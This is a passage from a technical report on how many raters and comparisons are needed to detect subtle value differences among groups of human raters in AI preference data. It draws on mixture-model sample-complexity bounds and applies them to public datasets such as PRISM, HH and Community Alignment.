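per rater. The fourth power enters here, for the same reason as on the line.

Fano's inequality then limits how often any method can identify the true candidate. If M candidates are equally likely, and no two have a divergence above K per rater, the chance of naming the right one is at most

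(nK + ln 2) / ln M

With 1,024 candidates, picking the right one half the time requires nK to be at least 2.8. Because log M grows in proportion to d, the number of raters must too.

The last step shows that assigning raters accurately would also identify the true candidate. The ideal rules for two candidates disagree on a noticeable share of raters, so a method that closely matched the true candidate's rule would reveal which candidate was true. This argument normally relies on the triangle inequality, which the error measure here does not satisfy, but Azizyan and colleagues prove a weaker version of the inequality that holds when the populations are close.

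### Differences confined to a few dimensions

If two groups agree on most things and differ in at most s of the d dimensions, Azizyan and colleagues' lower bound on the number of raters needed falls to the order of s log(d/s)/r⁴. This bound holds for r up to 0.1σ, at least 17 dimensions, and s between 5 and about a quarter of d. Their method discards the dimensions whose variance looks like pure noise, then splits the raters as before. The method needs on the order of s² log(d)/r⁴ raters.

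For groups that differ in 5 of 768 dimensions, the factor multiplying 1/r⁴ is about 25 in the lower bound and about 170 for the method, compared with 768 if the difference could lie anywhere. A developer with good reason to expect a narrow disagreement therefore needs far less data. Verzelen and Arias-Castro show that a search through every set of s dimensions can detect groups at close to the lower figure, but it is too slow to run even for moderate d.

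### When the noise level is unknown

The variance test works only if the analyst knows the noise variance. Otherwise, two groups at ±r with a noise variance of 1 look much like one group with a noise variance of 1 + r². The two distributions have the same mean and variance, and their third moments also match because both are symmetric.

The distributions for the two groups and the single group first differ in the fourth moment. The average of x⁴ is 3 + 6r² + r⁴ for the two groups and 3 + 6r² + 3r⁴ for the single group. The gap is 2r⁴, and the number of raters needed to detect it grows as 1/r⁸. The table gives the number of raters needed for 10% error rates, using the variance when the noise is known and the fourth moment when it is not.

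| Distance r, in units of the noise | Raters needed, noise known | Raters needed, noise unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 8,500 | about 18 million |
| 0.1 | about 130,000 | about 4.1 billion |
| 0.05 | about 2.1 million | about 1 trillion |

Uneven groups are easier to find in this case because they make the distribution lopsided, which changes its third moment. Verzelen and Arias-Castro prove that, even with the best possible test, the number of raters needed then grows as the inverse sixth power of the distance between the groups, rather than the inverse eighth power for equal groups. If the two groups stay 0.2 apart but split 30/70, about 90 million raters are enough.

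Locating groups takes more raters when the data have more dimensions. Bui (2026), in *Sharp Dimension-Dependent Rates for Gaussian Mixtures with an Unknown Common Covariance*, allows the noise any covariance matrix that all groups share and whose variances stay within fixed limits. With at most two groups, the smallest achievable error in locating them is of order (d/n)^(1/8), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of raters. The number of raters needed is therefore proportional to d divided by the eighth power of the target error.

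Measuring each rater twice avoids the problem. If the noise in the two measurements is independent, the product of the measurements averages r² whatever the noise variance. About 66,000 raters measured twice are then enough to detect a difference of r = 0.1, compared with 4.1 billion measured once.

However, this finding would show only that raters differ in some lasting way, not that they form two groups. Their values might follow a smooth bell curve with variance r². Adding bell-shaped noise gives another bell curve, with variance 1 + r², so telling two groups from a smooth spread is the same eighth-power problem as before. At r = 0.1, it takes about 270 million raters with two measurements each, or about 50,000 with twenty each. A developer with few measurements per rater may therefore be able to establish that values vary, but not whether raters form groups.

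### Two groups about which nothing is known

*Tight Bounds for Learning a Mixture of Two Gaussians* (Hardt and Price, 2014) covers the most general two-group case, in which each group has its own unknown mean, variance and share of the population. Estimating both means to within ε times the whole mixture's standard deviation, and both variances to within ε² times its variance, takes on the order of 1/ε¹² samples. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of samples by 4,096.

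The lower bound uses two mixtures that are easy to confuse. The first is an even split between a bell curve with mean −1 and variance 1 and another with mean 1 and variance 2. The second puts 29.68% of its weight on a bell curve with mean −1.2257 and variance 0.6100, and the rest on one with mean 0.5173 and variance 2.3960. The mixtures have quite different components, but their first five moments match.

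Hardt and Price then add the same amount of extra noise to both distributions. They prove that if two distributions agree on their first j moments, adding noise with standard deviation σ reduces the squared Hellinger distance between them to the order of 1/σ^(2j+2). The Hellinger distance is another measure of how easy it is to tell two distributions apart using data, and the number of samples needed grows as the inverse of its square. With five matching moments, that number grows as σ¹². Increasing the noise has the same effect as shrinking the difference between the groups.

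Karl Pearson found two valid mixtures that matched the first five moments of his crab measurements, and he chose the one whose sixth moment was closer to the data. Hardt and Price's method also uses six moments, but it tolerates errors in the moment estimates and reaches the 1/ε¹² rate.

The twelfth power applies only to the worst cases. If the two means are at least about one standard deviation apart, order 1/ε² samples are enough, as they would be with labelled groups. In d dimensions, the number of samples needed grows only by a factor of order log d, because Hardt and Price measure the error in each dimension separately. Small errors in hundreds of dimensions can still add up to a large distance between value vectors.

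### More than two groups

A rule in Hardt and Price's proof explains all the exponents so far. The exponent is twice the order of the first moment on which two rival explanations differ. Two equal groups first differ from one group in the second moment if the noise is known, which gives the fourth power, and in the fourth moment if it is unknown, which gives the eighth. More groups add more unknown quantities that can be adjusted to match moments, so rival explanations can match on more moments before they differ.

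Doss, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal estimation of high-dimensional Gaussian location mixtures*, study up to k groups with known noise and unknown shares. The groups' means must lie within a fixed distance of zero but may be as close together as they like. The error is the earth mover's distance between the estimated and true distributions of value vectors. Up to constants that depend on k, the smallest worst-case error is

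(d/n)^(1/4) + n^(−1/(4k−2))

The first term comes from finding the few directions in which the groups differ. The second comes from locating the groups within those directions, and it would remain even if d were 1. Two different sets of k groups can share their first 2k − 2 moments and first differ at moment 2k − 1. Doubling 2k − 1 gives 4k − 2.

The exponent is lower when the groups are known to be equal in size. *Pair Correlation Factor and the Sample Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures* (Aryan, 2025) shows that on the order of 1/ε^(2k) samples are then enough to locate k groups on a line if the closest two groups are about ε apart. The table compares the exponents of 1/ε, ordered from the case where the analyst knows the most to the case where the analyst knows the least.

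| What is unknown | Exponent for k groups | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 2k | 4 | 6 | 10 | Aryan |
| Means and shares | 4k − 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 | Doss and colleagues |
| Means, shares and the common noise | 4k | 8 | 12 | 20 | Bui |
| Means, shares and each group's own noise | at least 6k − 2 | 12 | at least 16 | at least 28 | Hardt and Price |

For two groups, the general formula in the last row would give 10, but the pair of mixtures with five matching moments raises it to 12.

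The next table applies Doss and colleagues' rate to a million raters. It sets the unknown constants to 1, so it shows only orders of magnitude. The errors are in units of the noise.

| Groups | Error in locating the groups | Factor by which raters must increase to halve it | Dimensions above which finding the directions is the larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 64 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1,024 | about 4,000 |
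| 5 | 0.46 | 262,144 | about 46,000 |

With 768 dimensions, the error from finding the directions is 0.17, more than the 0.10 for two groups but less than the error for three or five groups. On these figures, a million raters with one measurement each could not locate three groups that are 0.1 from their common mean.

### Why a model can predict well with the wrong groups

Doss and colleagues also study how accurately an analyst can estimate the overall distribution of measurements, without identifying the groups that produced it. The smallest worst-case error, in Hellinger distance, is of order √(d/n) for any fixed number of groups. With 20 dimensions and a million raters this is about 0.0045, again with the constant set to 1. A nearly perfect estimate of the overall distribution can therefore come with a very inaccurate estimate of the groups.

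Suppose half the raters have a value of 0.1 and half have −0.1, with a noise level of 1. A rival model places 20% of raters at −0.2 and 80% at 0.05. The two models have the same mean and variance, as in the earlier example of an even split and a small minority. The probabilities they give to any outcome differ by at most about 0.02 percentage points. An analyst would need about 18 million raters to tell them apart with 10% error rates.

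Checking each model's predictions on new raters, the usual test of a fitted model, would not separate them with less data than that.

Fitting more groups than exist makes the groups harder to estimate accurately. For a true mixture that stays fixed while the data grow, *Weak Limits of Parameter Estimation in Strongly Identifiable Mixture Models* (2026) gives an error in the groups of the same order as the error in the overall distribution if the analyst fits the right number of groups. If the analyst allows extra groups, the error in the groups is of the order of the square root of the error in the distribution. An error of 0.001 in the distribution could then mean an error of about 0.03 in the groups.

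If the true means form k₀ well-separated clusters and the analyst allows k groups, Doss and colleagues give the worst-case error in one dimension as order n^(−1/(4(k−k₀)+2)). With two true clusters, the error is of order n^(−1/2) for two fitted groups, n^(−1/6) for three and n^(−1/10) for four. *Characterizing Heterogeneous Rates in Finite Mixture Estimation via Partial Optimal Transport* (2026) traces this result to work by Heinrich and Kahn. Each extra group a developer adds to be safe therefore makes the worst-case error shrink more slowly as n grows.

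### Crowded groups and very many groups

The exponents above assume that all k groups may be close together. *On the Geometry of Separation in Finite Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that the exponent for the separation depends on the number of groups in the densest cluster rather than the total number of groups.

Aryan measures crowding with the pair correlation factor, which for each group is the product of its distances to all the other groups. For groups of equal size and equal, known noise, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε² divided by the square of the smallest factor. If two groups are ε apart and all others are far away, the smallest factor is of order ε, so the number of samples needed is of order 1/ε⁴. With three groups in a row, each ε from the next, it rises to order 1/ε⁶.

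Finding nine groups in three distant clusters of three would also take only on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples, whereas Aryan estimates that an earlier general method would need more than 1/ε²⁴. Several subtle disagreements are easier to detect if each divides a different, clearly distinct part of the population. Aryan has proved the result only for groups with equal noise levels, but conjectures that a similar product determines the number of samples needed when noise levels differ.

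When there are many groups, even sizeable differences can be hard to resolve. *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* (Regev and Vijayaraghavan, 2017) shows that k groups must be separated by at least order √(log k), in units of the noise, for the number of samples to grow no faster than some fixed power of k, the dimension and the desired precision. Below that order, some mixtures of k groups in about log k dimensions need more samples than any fixed power of k. Most mixtures with randomly placed means are this hard. Even above the threshold, the paper's general method runs too slowly to be practical. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (2026) examines whether fast methods need a larger separation when groups outnumber dimensions.

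An analyst can also leave the number of groups open and use maximum likelihood, as Vinayak and colleagues did for repeated answers. *Adaptivity of the NPMLE to finitely discrete mixing distributions in Gaussian/Poisson mixtures* (2026) examines this approach. If values can follow any distribution, the error in estimating it shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of raters, n. If the raters fall into a fixed, finite number of groups along one dimension, the error can shrink as n^(−1/4), even when the analyst doesn't specify that number.

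## The smallest detectable difference in preference data

Raters supply choices rather than measurements, so a developer needs the limits for unlabelled groups in another form. Given n raters who each make m comparisons, how small can r be before no test can find the groups? The threshold below is a calculation for a simplified case, not a published theorem. It rests on four assumptions:

- The raters form two equal groups, whose value vectors lie at distance r on either side of the common mean, along an unknown direction *u* in d dimensions.
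- The average rater is close to a 50/50 choice on every pair.
- The feature differences *x* average zero, have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other.
- r is small, and a rater's answers are independent once that rater's values are fixed.

In these units, r is the shift in logits on a typical pair. At r = 0.1, for a pair one standard deviation along the dividing direction, one group chooses A about 52.5% of the time and the other about 47.5%.

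### From pairs of answers to a threshold

Score a choice of A as y = 1 and a choice of B as y = −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, as Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, point out, a rater's average answer to a pair is tanh(*w*·*x*/2). For small logits this is close to *w*·*x*/2, so a rater in the group at r*u* gives the answer y with probability

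½ (1 + y r (*u*·*x*)/2)

and a rater in the other group gives it with the same expression but a minus sign.

Now take all m answers from one rater. Divide their probability in the divided population by their probability if everyone chose at random. The ratio is the average, over the two groups, of a product of m factors of the form 1 ± y r (*u*·*x*)/2. Multiplying out gives a 1, then terms containing one answer, then terms containing two answers, and so on. The one-answer terms have opposite signs in the two groups and cancel. The largest terms left are those for two answers i and j:

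r² yᵢ yⱼ (*u*·*x*ᵢ)(*u*·*x*ⱼ) / 4

A rater who gives m answers supplies m(m − 1)/2 of these pairs, so a rater who gives one answer supplies none. If every rater gives only one answer, the ratio is exactly 1, and the divided population produces the same data as a population choosing at random, for any number of raters. This generalizes the result that Saravanan and colleagues proved for a single pair of responses, where persistent disagreement also showed up only in repeated answers from the same person.

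The chi-square divergence is the average of the squared ratio, minus 1. When everyone chooses at random, the terms for different pairs of answers are uncorrelated, and each has an average square of r⁴/16. If the analyst knows the direction *u*, each rater therefore contributes

m(m − 1)/2 × r⁴/16 = m(m − 1) r⁴ / 32

If the analyst does not know the direction, the calculation averages over all of them, as in the Gaussian case. For n raters,

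1 + χ² ≤ average of exp( n m(m − 1) r⁴ (*u*·*v*)² / 32 )

where *u* and *v* are two random directions. In many dimensions (*u*·*v*)² behaves like the square of a standard normal variable divided by d, and the average works out at

1 / √( 1 − n m(m − 1) r⁴ / (16d) )

This stays modest until the fraction under the root gets close to 1, and then it shoots up. The threshold is the point where the fraction reaches 1:

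**n · m(m − 1) ≈ 16d / r⁴**

No test can keep both error rates at 10% with less than about 80% of this amount of data. The 16 comes from the noise in each choice. Near 50/50, one comparison gives as much information about a rater's logit as a measurement with a standard deviation of 2 logits. That standard deviation is raised to the fourth power, and 2⁴ = 16.

One answer per rater also fails at a task that sounds easier, ranking AI models by how much users value them on average. Suppose 70% of users prefer model A by 1 logit and 30% prefer model B by 3 logits. The average preference favours B by 0.2 logits, but A wins 52.6% of single comparisons because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens for strong preferences. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many times each user must repeat a comparison to get the ranking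 right. If Δ is the smallest gap between two models' average values, a simple method that averages each user's estimated preference needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, because cutting off estimates outside the allowed range biases them. Methods that correct this bias need only on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats, and no method can improve on that order. When every choice is close to even, the curve is nearly straight, so win rates rank the models correctly without repeats, though repeats still help find disagreement among users.

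### How many raters it takes

The table gives n from the threshold formula.

| r | d | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 20 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 260 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 2,600 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 768 | 3.8 million | 384,000 | 20,200 | 780 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 800,000 | 80,000 | 4,200 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 8 million | 800,000 | 42,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 768 | 61 million | 6.1 million | 323,000 | 12,400 |
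| 0.05 | 10 | 12.8 million | 1.3 million | 67,000 | 2,600 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 128 million | 12.8 million | 674,000 | 25,900 |
| 0.05 | 768 | 983 million | 98 million | 5.2 million | 199,000 |

Halving r takes 16 times as many raters, or about four times as many answers from the same raters. The entry of ten raters is too small to take literally, since ten people can't represent a population.

These are minimum figures, and a working test needs more. One such test multiplies the two choices and the two sets of feature differences for every pair of answers from the same rater, averages the resulting d × d tables over all raters, and finds the direction in which the average is largest. This test starts to work at the threshold when there are many dimensions, but needs more raters when there are few. Keeping both error rates at 10% takes roughly twice the threshold number of raters for 100 dimensions,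 five times for ten and thirteen times for one. The figure for one dimension agrees with the earlier example, in which detecting a 55/45 split on a single question took 65,700 raters answering twice. Because r enters to the fourth power, the fivefold increase in raters for ten dimensions corresponds to an r only 1.5 times as large, so a developer should expect to detect groups at about 1.5 times the r in the table.

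### Small minorities

The two-answer terms depend on the variance of raters' values along the dividing direction. For an even split this is r². If a share e of raters belongs to a minority and the groups are D apart, it is e(1 − e)D², as in the Gaussian model, and this takes the place of r² in the formula:

n · m(m − 1) ≈ 16d / ( e(1 − e)D² )²

The number of raters needed is inversely proportional to the square of e(1 − e), where e is the minority's share of raters. This product is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0475 for a 5% minority, so detecting the 5% minority takes about 28 times as many raters at the same separation. With a separation of 0.2 logits (r = 0.1 in an even split), ten dimensions and twenty answers each, the number rises from 4,200 to about 117,000. A 1% minority would need about 640 times as many raters as an even split, or 2.7 million.

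The formula makes a small group with strong views seem harder to detect than it is. Three or more answers per rater reveal some of the skew caused by groups of unequal size, and with many answers per rater, a few unusual raters may also stand out individually. Neither helps much when the difference between groups is small compared with the noise in each rater's full set of answers.

### More answers or more people

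If a developer can collect only a fixed number of comparisons, N = nm, the left side of the threshold formula becomes N(m − 1), so asking fewer people more questions each always lowers r. The next table shows the effect for 100,000 comparisons and ten dimensions.

| Answers per rater | Raters | Smallest r for an even split | Expected raters from a 5% group | Chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
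| 1 | 100,000 | none | 5,000 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 50,000 | 0.20 | 2,500 | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.10 | 250 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 50 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 1 | 64% |

The last two columns address a gap in the formula, which assumes that each group's share of the sample equals its share of the population. This assumption fails when there are few raters. A developer needs about 60 raters for a 95% chance of including anyone from a 5% group. Those 60 would include three members of the group on average, too few for an analyst to tell a shared view from personal quirks. For a 95% chance of including at least ten members, the developer needs about 310 raters.

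With this budget, a thousand raters giving a hundred answers each looks like a good compromise. Using a hundred raters would lower r only from 0.06 to 0.04, and would leave about five raters from the minority.

### Shared directions

The formula already assumes that the groups differ along a single direction, and the factor d appears because that direction is unknown. If a developer knew that raters' values vary only along k shared directions, they could search only within those, and k would replace d. Going from 4,096 features to ten would cut the number of raters needed by a factor of about 410, and the smallest detectable r by a factor of 4.5.

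*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model on this idea. Like the model of Barreto and colleagues, it combines a small set of shared reward functions with weights for each rater. The paper tests the model on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated AI responses, using 643 raters to train the shared functions and 643 new raters. The training raters averaged only 3.84 examples each. At that n and m, the threshold is r ≈ 0.39 for ten dimensions. For all 4,096 features that the method starts from, it is about 1.75 logits, which means that on a typical pair one group chooses A 85% of the time and the other 15%.

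Even so, the method predicted the choices of new raters with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for a pooled model using the same features. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that PRISM's raters differ by much more than 0.1 logits, though some of the gain could come from differences in how the two models were fitted. The overall gain was smaller, from 63.7% to 66.5%, on summaries of Reddit posts judged by paid workers, with 150 examples from each training rater.

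One possible reason is that the workers followed a rubric. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that strict rubrics make data sets uniform because raters apply the rubric's criteria instead of their own. A developer who writes detailed instructions may shrink r before collecting any data.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a result by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons are enough to determine a new rater's weights once the shared functions are known. Ten comparisons can identify a rater with strong and unusual tastes, but not one who leans slightly towards caution. Under the assumptions above, ten near-even comparisons leave a standard error of about 2/√10, or 0.63 logits, in each weight. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 400 comparisons.

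### What it costs to learn the shared directions

Learning the shared directions also takes data. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, study n users choosing among M items. Put every user's score for every item in a table with n rows and M columns, and suppose each row is a mixture of the same k basic rows. The table then has rank k, and about k(n + M) numbers are enough to describe it. They prove that each user must supply on the order of

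k (1 + M/n)

comparisons for the users' preferences to be learned to a fixed accuracy, and that this many is also enough, up to a factor of the squared logarithm of n + M. With far more users than items, each user needs only about k comparisons, however many items there are.

Language models are in the opposite situation, because almost every response is a new item. PRISM has 68,371 rated responses and 1,500 raters, so M/n is about 46. With five basic rows, the bound is on the order of 230 comparisons per rater, far more than the average PRISM rater supplied. A developer can avoid this bound only by describing responses with features shared across responses, as Bose and colleagues do.

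Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of a model in which each rater has an ideal point in feature space and prefers responses closer to it. Every ideal point is a weighted average of K shared prototypes. With D features, the number of comparisons needed per rater falls from order D to order K, ignoring logarithmic factors, once there are on the order of D² raters. For 768 features, D² is about 590,000, which is more raters than any of the public data sets discussed below has. Because the result is an upper bound, the method may do well with fewer raters, but the theorem does not guarantee this at realistic sizes.

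A simpler structure, in which raters fall into distinct types and judge a fixed set of items, helps. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) replaces each rater's long list of pairwise results with one number per item, its wins minus its losses. This removes most of the noise and keeps the distance between the types nearly unchanged. If there are k types and about as many items as raters, then k² comparisons per rater, times some logarithms, are enough to place almost all raters correctly. However, the theorem requires the items' scores to span at least some fixed range. If all scores are equal, the types cannot be identified, and the theorem does not show how fast the required number of comparisons grows as the scores approach equality.

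A method estimates its shared directions mostly from the large differences between raters. The lower d helps detect a subtle disagreement only if the disagreement lies along one of those directions. Otherwise, the low-dimensional model discards it before any test for groups begins.

### The limit in public data sets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In the first turn of each conversation, up to four models answered and the participant rated every response on a scale. In later turns, the participant rated two responses from the model they had liked best. Counting one choice per conversation, m is about 5 choices per person. With ten dimensions, the threshold is r ≈ 0.27, so two equal groups would have to choose A about 57% and 43% of the time on a typical pair for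 any test to detect them. A 5% minority would have to differ from the majority by about 1.24 logits, which is roughly the difference between choosing A 50% and 78% of the time.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) includes the later turns and counts a median of 19 comparisons per PRISM participant. Using 19 for m would lower r to 0.13. But the later turns compare responses from the same model, which Kirk and colleagues found are more alike in style and content, and get closer scores, than responses from different models. The later comparisons therefore carry less information, and the true r lies between 0.13 and the higher estimate.

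*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes HH, the preference data that Anthropic collected for an early assistant. Workers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. About twenty workers supplied roughly 80% of the data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues list 169,352 comparisons from 115 workers, an average of about 1,470 each. At that average, the threshold would be r ≈ 0.03, but the published data do not show which worker gave which answer, so an analyst cannot form the pairs of answers needed for the calculation.

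An analyst could still link the comparisons from one conversation, typically about four, by matching their shared text. Treating each conversation as a separate rater gives about 42,000 raters with m = 4 and r ≈ 0.13. But comparisons from the same conversation also share a topic, which can make the answers agree for reasons unrelated to the worker's values. Bai and colleagues also left out ties and the weakest preferences, which are the choices a slight difference in values is most likely to change.

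Community Alignment, a data set by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, with a median of 67 per person. Participants chose among four responses, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. The detection threshold is r ≈ 0.06. If the turns within a conversation are too alike to count separately, the threshold rises to r ≈ 0.09, based on the median of 26 conversations per person.

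MultiPref has fewer annotators, but each gave more answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the answers came from a pool of 227 annotators, with each pair judged by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Each annotator gave about 184 answers on average, or 136 after removing the 26% that are ties, and r is 0.07 or 0.08. HelpSteer2 has more pairs, 12,000, with three to five annotators for each. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators disagreed about the better response in 24% of HelpSteer2's examples, leaving out cases where every preference was slight. Because HelpSteer2 has no rater records, m is effectively 1.

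The table lists these alongside Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two models. Aiyer and Shao cite an Arena data set from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

| Data set | n | m | Smallest r, d = 10 | Smallest r, d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, one choice per conversation | 1,500 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| PRISM, all turns | 1,500 | 19 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Arena, January 2024 | 90,000 | 2.7 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
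| MultiPref, with ties | 227 | 184 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| HH, if workers were identified | 115 | 1,470 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| HelpSteer2 | not recorded | not recorded | none | none |

Arena has sixty times as many people as PRISM, but its users vote fewer than three times each, so it reaches about the same r as PRISM does with all turns included.

All these figures apply when every rater gives the same number of answers. In practice a few people give many, and because m enters as m(m − 1), they count for much more than their share. In HH, labelling the answers of just the twenty busiest workers would bring r down to about 0.02. But the result would describe only those twenty people, and a group that small has a 36% chance of including nobody from a 5% minority.

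### Where the approximation breaks

The threshold assumes choices close to 50/50. If the average rater chooses A 80% of the time, each answer carries less information about small differences, and the number of raters needed rises by a factor of 2.4. At 90% the factor is 7.7. The Bradley–Terry curve also bends away from an even choice, which leaves a faint signal of the groups in pooled answers, so even m = 1 provides a little information. The earlier analyst with more than four million answers to one pair was looking for this signal.

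The straight-line approximation also fails for large r. It overstates the average answer by less than 1% at 0.27 logits, 8% at 1 logit and 31% at 2 logits. Groups that far apart produce a weaker signal than the formula predicts, so the 1.75 logits for the smaller PRISM sample is too low.

A more serious problem is the assumption that responses vary equally in every direction. If their spread along the dividing direction is half what the formula assumes, the groups' effect on choices is also halved, and detection takes 16 times as many raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found such limited variation in practice when they asked 21 language models for responses to everyday prompts and classified the values in them. In 60–80% of cases, none of a model's four responses reflected traditional values or stressed economic and physical security, so raters who care about those values would have had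 no suitable response to choose. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. Diversifying responses in this way may be a much cheaper way for a developer to find subtle differences than recruiting 16 times as many raters.

Correlated features cause a similar difficulty. If thorough responses are nearly always long, raters who value thoroughness and raters who value length will agree on almost every pair. Only the few short but thorough responses distinguish the two groups.

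PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, so people with different values judged different material, whereas the calculation assumes that everyone's pairs come from the same pool. The formula leaves out random or careless answers, which raise the true limit further.

When r√m/2 is close to 1 (about 400 answers per rater at r = 0.1), an analyst who knows the dividing direction can assign raters to groups with about 84% accuracy. Terms with four or more answers, which the simple formula drops, then become important. The lower bound still holds in this range, but the number of raters matters more than it does in the formula.

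As with repeated measurements, a difference that crosses the threshold could still come from a smooth spread of raters rather than two groups. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, each of whom picked preferred responses to twenty prompts. In every country the scores had a single peak near the balanced position, with many people well to either side. A smooth spread of values fits that shape, but so would two moderately separated groups, because scores based on so few answers would overlap enough to form one peak. Distinguishing two equal groups at r = 0.1 from a smooth spread of the same width would take nearly nine million raters with twenty answers each, even if the analyst already knew which direction to look in.

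## When the rater groups are known in advance

Many data sets record each rater's age, gender, country or politics. With these labels, an analyst can compare the groups directly instead of inferring them from the answers, which makes subtle differences far easier to detect.

### Why a label changes the law

When each rater's group is known, the analyst can average each group separately and look for a gap of 2r between the averages. This gap is proportional to r, so the number of raters needed grows as 1/r². Without group labels, the opposite differences of two equal groups cancel out in the pooled average, and the number of raters needed grows as 1/r⁴.

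The number of dimensions also matters less. *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) gives a test of whether measurements in d dimensions have a mean of zero. An analyst can compare two groups with it by pairing each rater in one group with a rater in the other and subtracting their measurements. The test splits these differences into two halves, averages each half, multiplies the two averages dimension by dimension, and adds up the products.

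If the groups have the same mean, the total averages zero, because the noise in the two halves is independent. With n differences in each half, the total varies by about √d/n by chance. If the true difference has length ε, the total averages ε². The test therefore works once n is of order √d/ε², and no test can improve on that order.

Estimating the difference takes more data, of order d/ε², because the errors in all d dimensions add up. *Nonasymptotic one- and two-sample tests in high dimension with unknown covariance structure* (Blanchard and Fermanian, 2021) shows that the relevant quantity is an effective number of dimensions, which is smaller than d when the noise is concentrated in a few directions.

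The table compares the tasks at r = 0.1 with 100 dimensions. Each rater supplies one measurement with a noise level of 1, and the detection figures are for 10% error rates.

| Task | Growth | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference between labelled groups | √d/r² | about 4,300 |
| Estimate that difference, with a typical error half its size | d/r² | about 40,000 |
| Detect unlabelled groups | d/r⁴ | at least 800,000 |

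Up to constant factors, detecting a difference without group labels takes the square of the number of raters needed with them. Labels also make minorities easier to detect. At the same separation, a 5% minority takes about five times as many raters to detect as an even split when both are labelled, and 28 times as many when neither is.

Under the same assumptions as the threshold for unlabelled groups, detecting r = 0.1 in 100 dimensions from comparisons takes about 17,000 answers in total. These can come from 17,000 raters who answer once each, even though unlabelled groups would be undetectable with one answer per rater when choices are close to even. They can also come from 850 raters who answer twenty times each, compared with the 42,000 raters needed without labels at the same number of answers each.

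The figure of 850 applies when everyone in a group has the same value vector. If individuals vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of s logits in each dimension, the number of raters needed is proportional to s² + 4/m. With s = 0.5 and m = 20 answers per rater, the number needed rises from 850 to about 1,900. Even unlimited answers from each rater would only lower it to about 1,100.

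### A two-sample test for comparisons

The calculation above relies on a Bradley–Terry model with known features. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) gives a test that needs no model of how people choose. Two groups compare the same items, and each group has its own probability that item i beats item j. The null hypothesis is that these probabilities are the same in both groups for every pair. The alternative is that their root-mean-square difference over all pairs is at least ε.

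Suppose each group compares every pair k times, and item i beats item j on X occasions in the first group and Y in the second. The test statistic is

T = (k/2) × sum over pairs of [ X(X − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + Y(Y − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2XY/k² ]

If the true probabilities for a pair are p and q, the three terms average p², q² and −2pq, so the bracket averages (p − q)². The test reports a difference if T is at least 11 times the number of items.

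Chance moves T by an amount proportional to the number of items. A real difference raises it in proportion to k × ε² × the square of the number of items. The smallest detectable difference, called the critical radius, is therefore given by

ε² ≈ constant / (k × number of items)

Rastogi and colleagues prove that no model-free test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With 20 items, ε = 0.05 and the constant set to 1, each group must compare each pair about 20 times. Estimating every probability to the same precision would take about 1,200 comparisons per pair.

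An analyst can set the threshold by permutation, shuffling the group labels many times and recomputing T each time to see how often the shuffled values reach the real one. When each rater gives many answers, the analyst should keep each rater's answers under the same label in every shuffle. Otherwise, a few raters with unusual tastes can look like a group difference.

The test fails if each group compares each pair only once. Suppose the first group chooses at random, while the second has a fixed favourite in every pair, and the favourites follow no pattern. The second group's single answers then look random too. Without assumptions about how people choose, no test can reliably tell this case from one where both groups choose at random.

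A Bradley–Terry model rules out such patternless preferences. Under this model, Rastogi and colleagues prove only that ε² must be at least of order 1/(k × (number of items)^1.5). Assuming the model could therefore reduce the number of comparisons needed by at most a factor of order √(number of items), or about ten for 100 items. They leave open whether any test achieves this reduction. In their simulations, their own test did equally well whether or not the data followed the model.

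The √d law suggests that the gain is real when choices are close to even. Without a model, each pair of items has its own unknown probability, so the number of unknowns grows as the square of the number of items. A Bradley–Terry model has only about one unknown per item. Substituting these counts for d reproduces the two formulas for ε².

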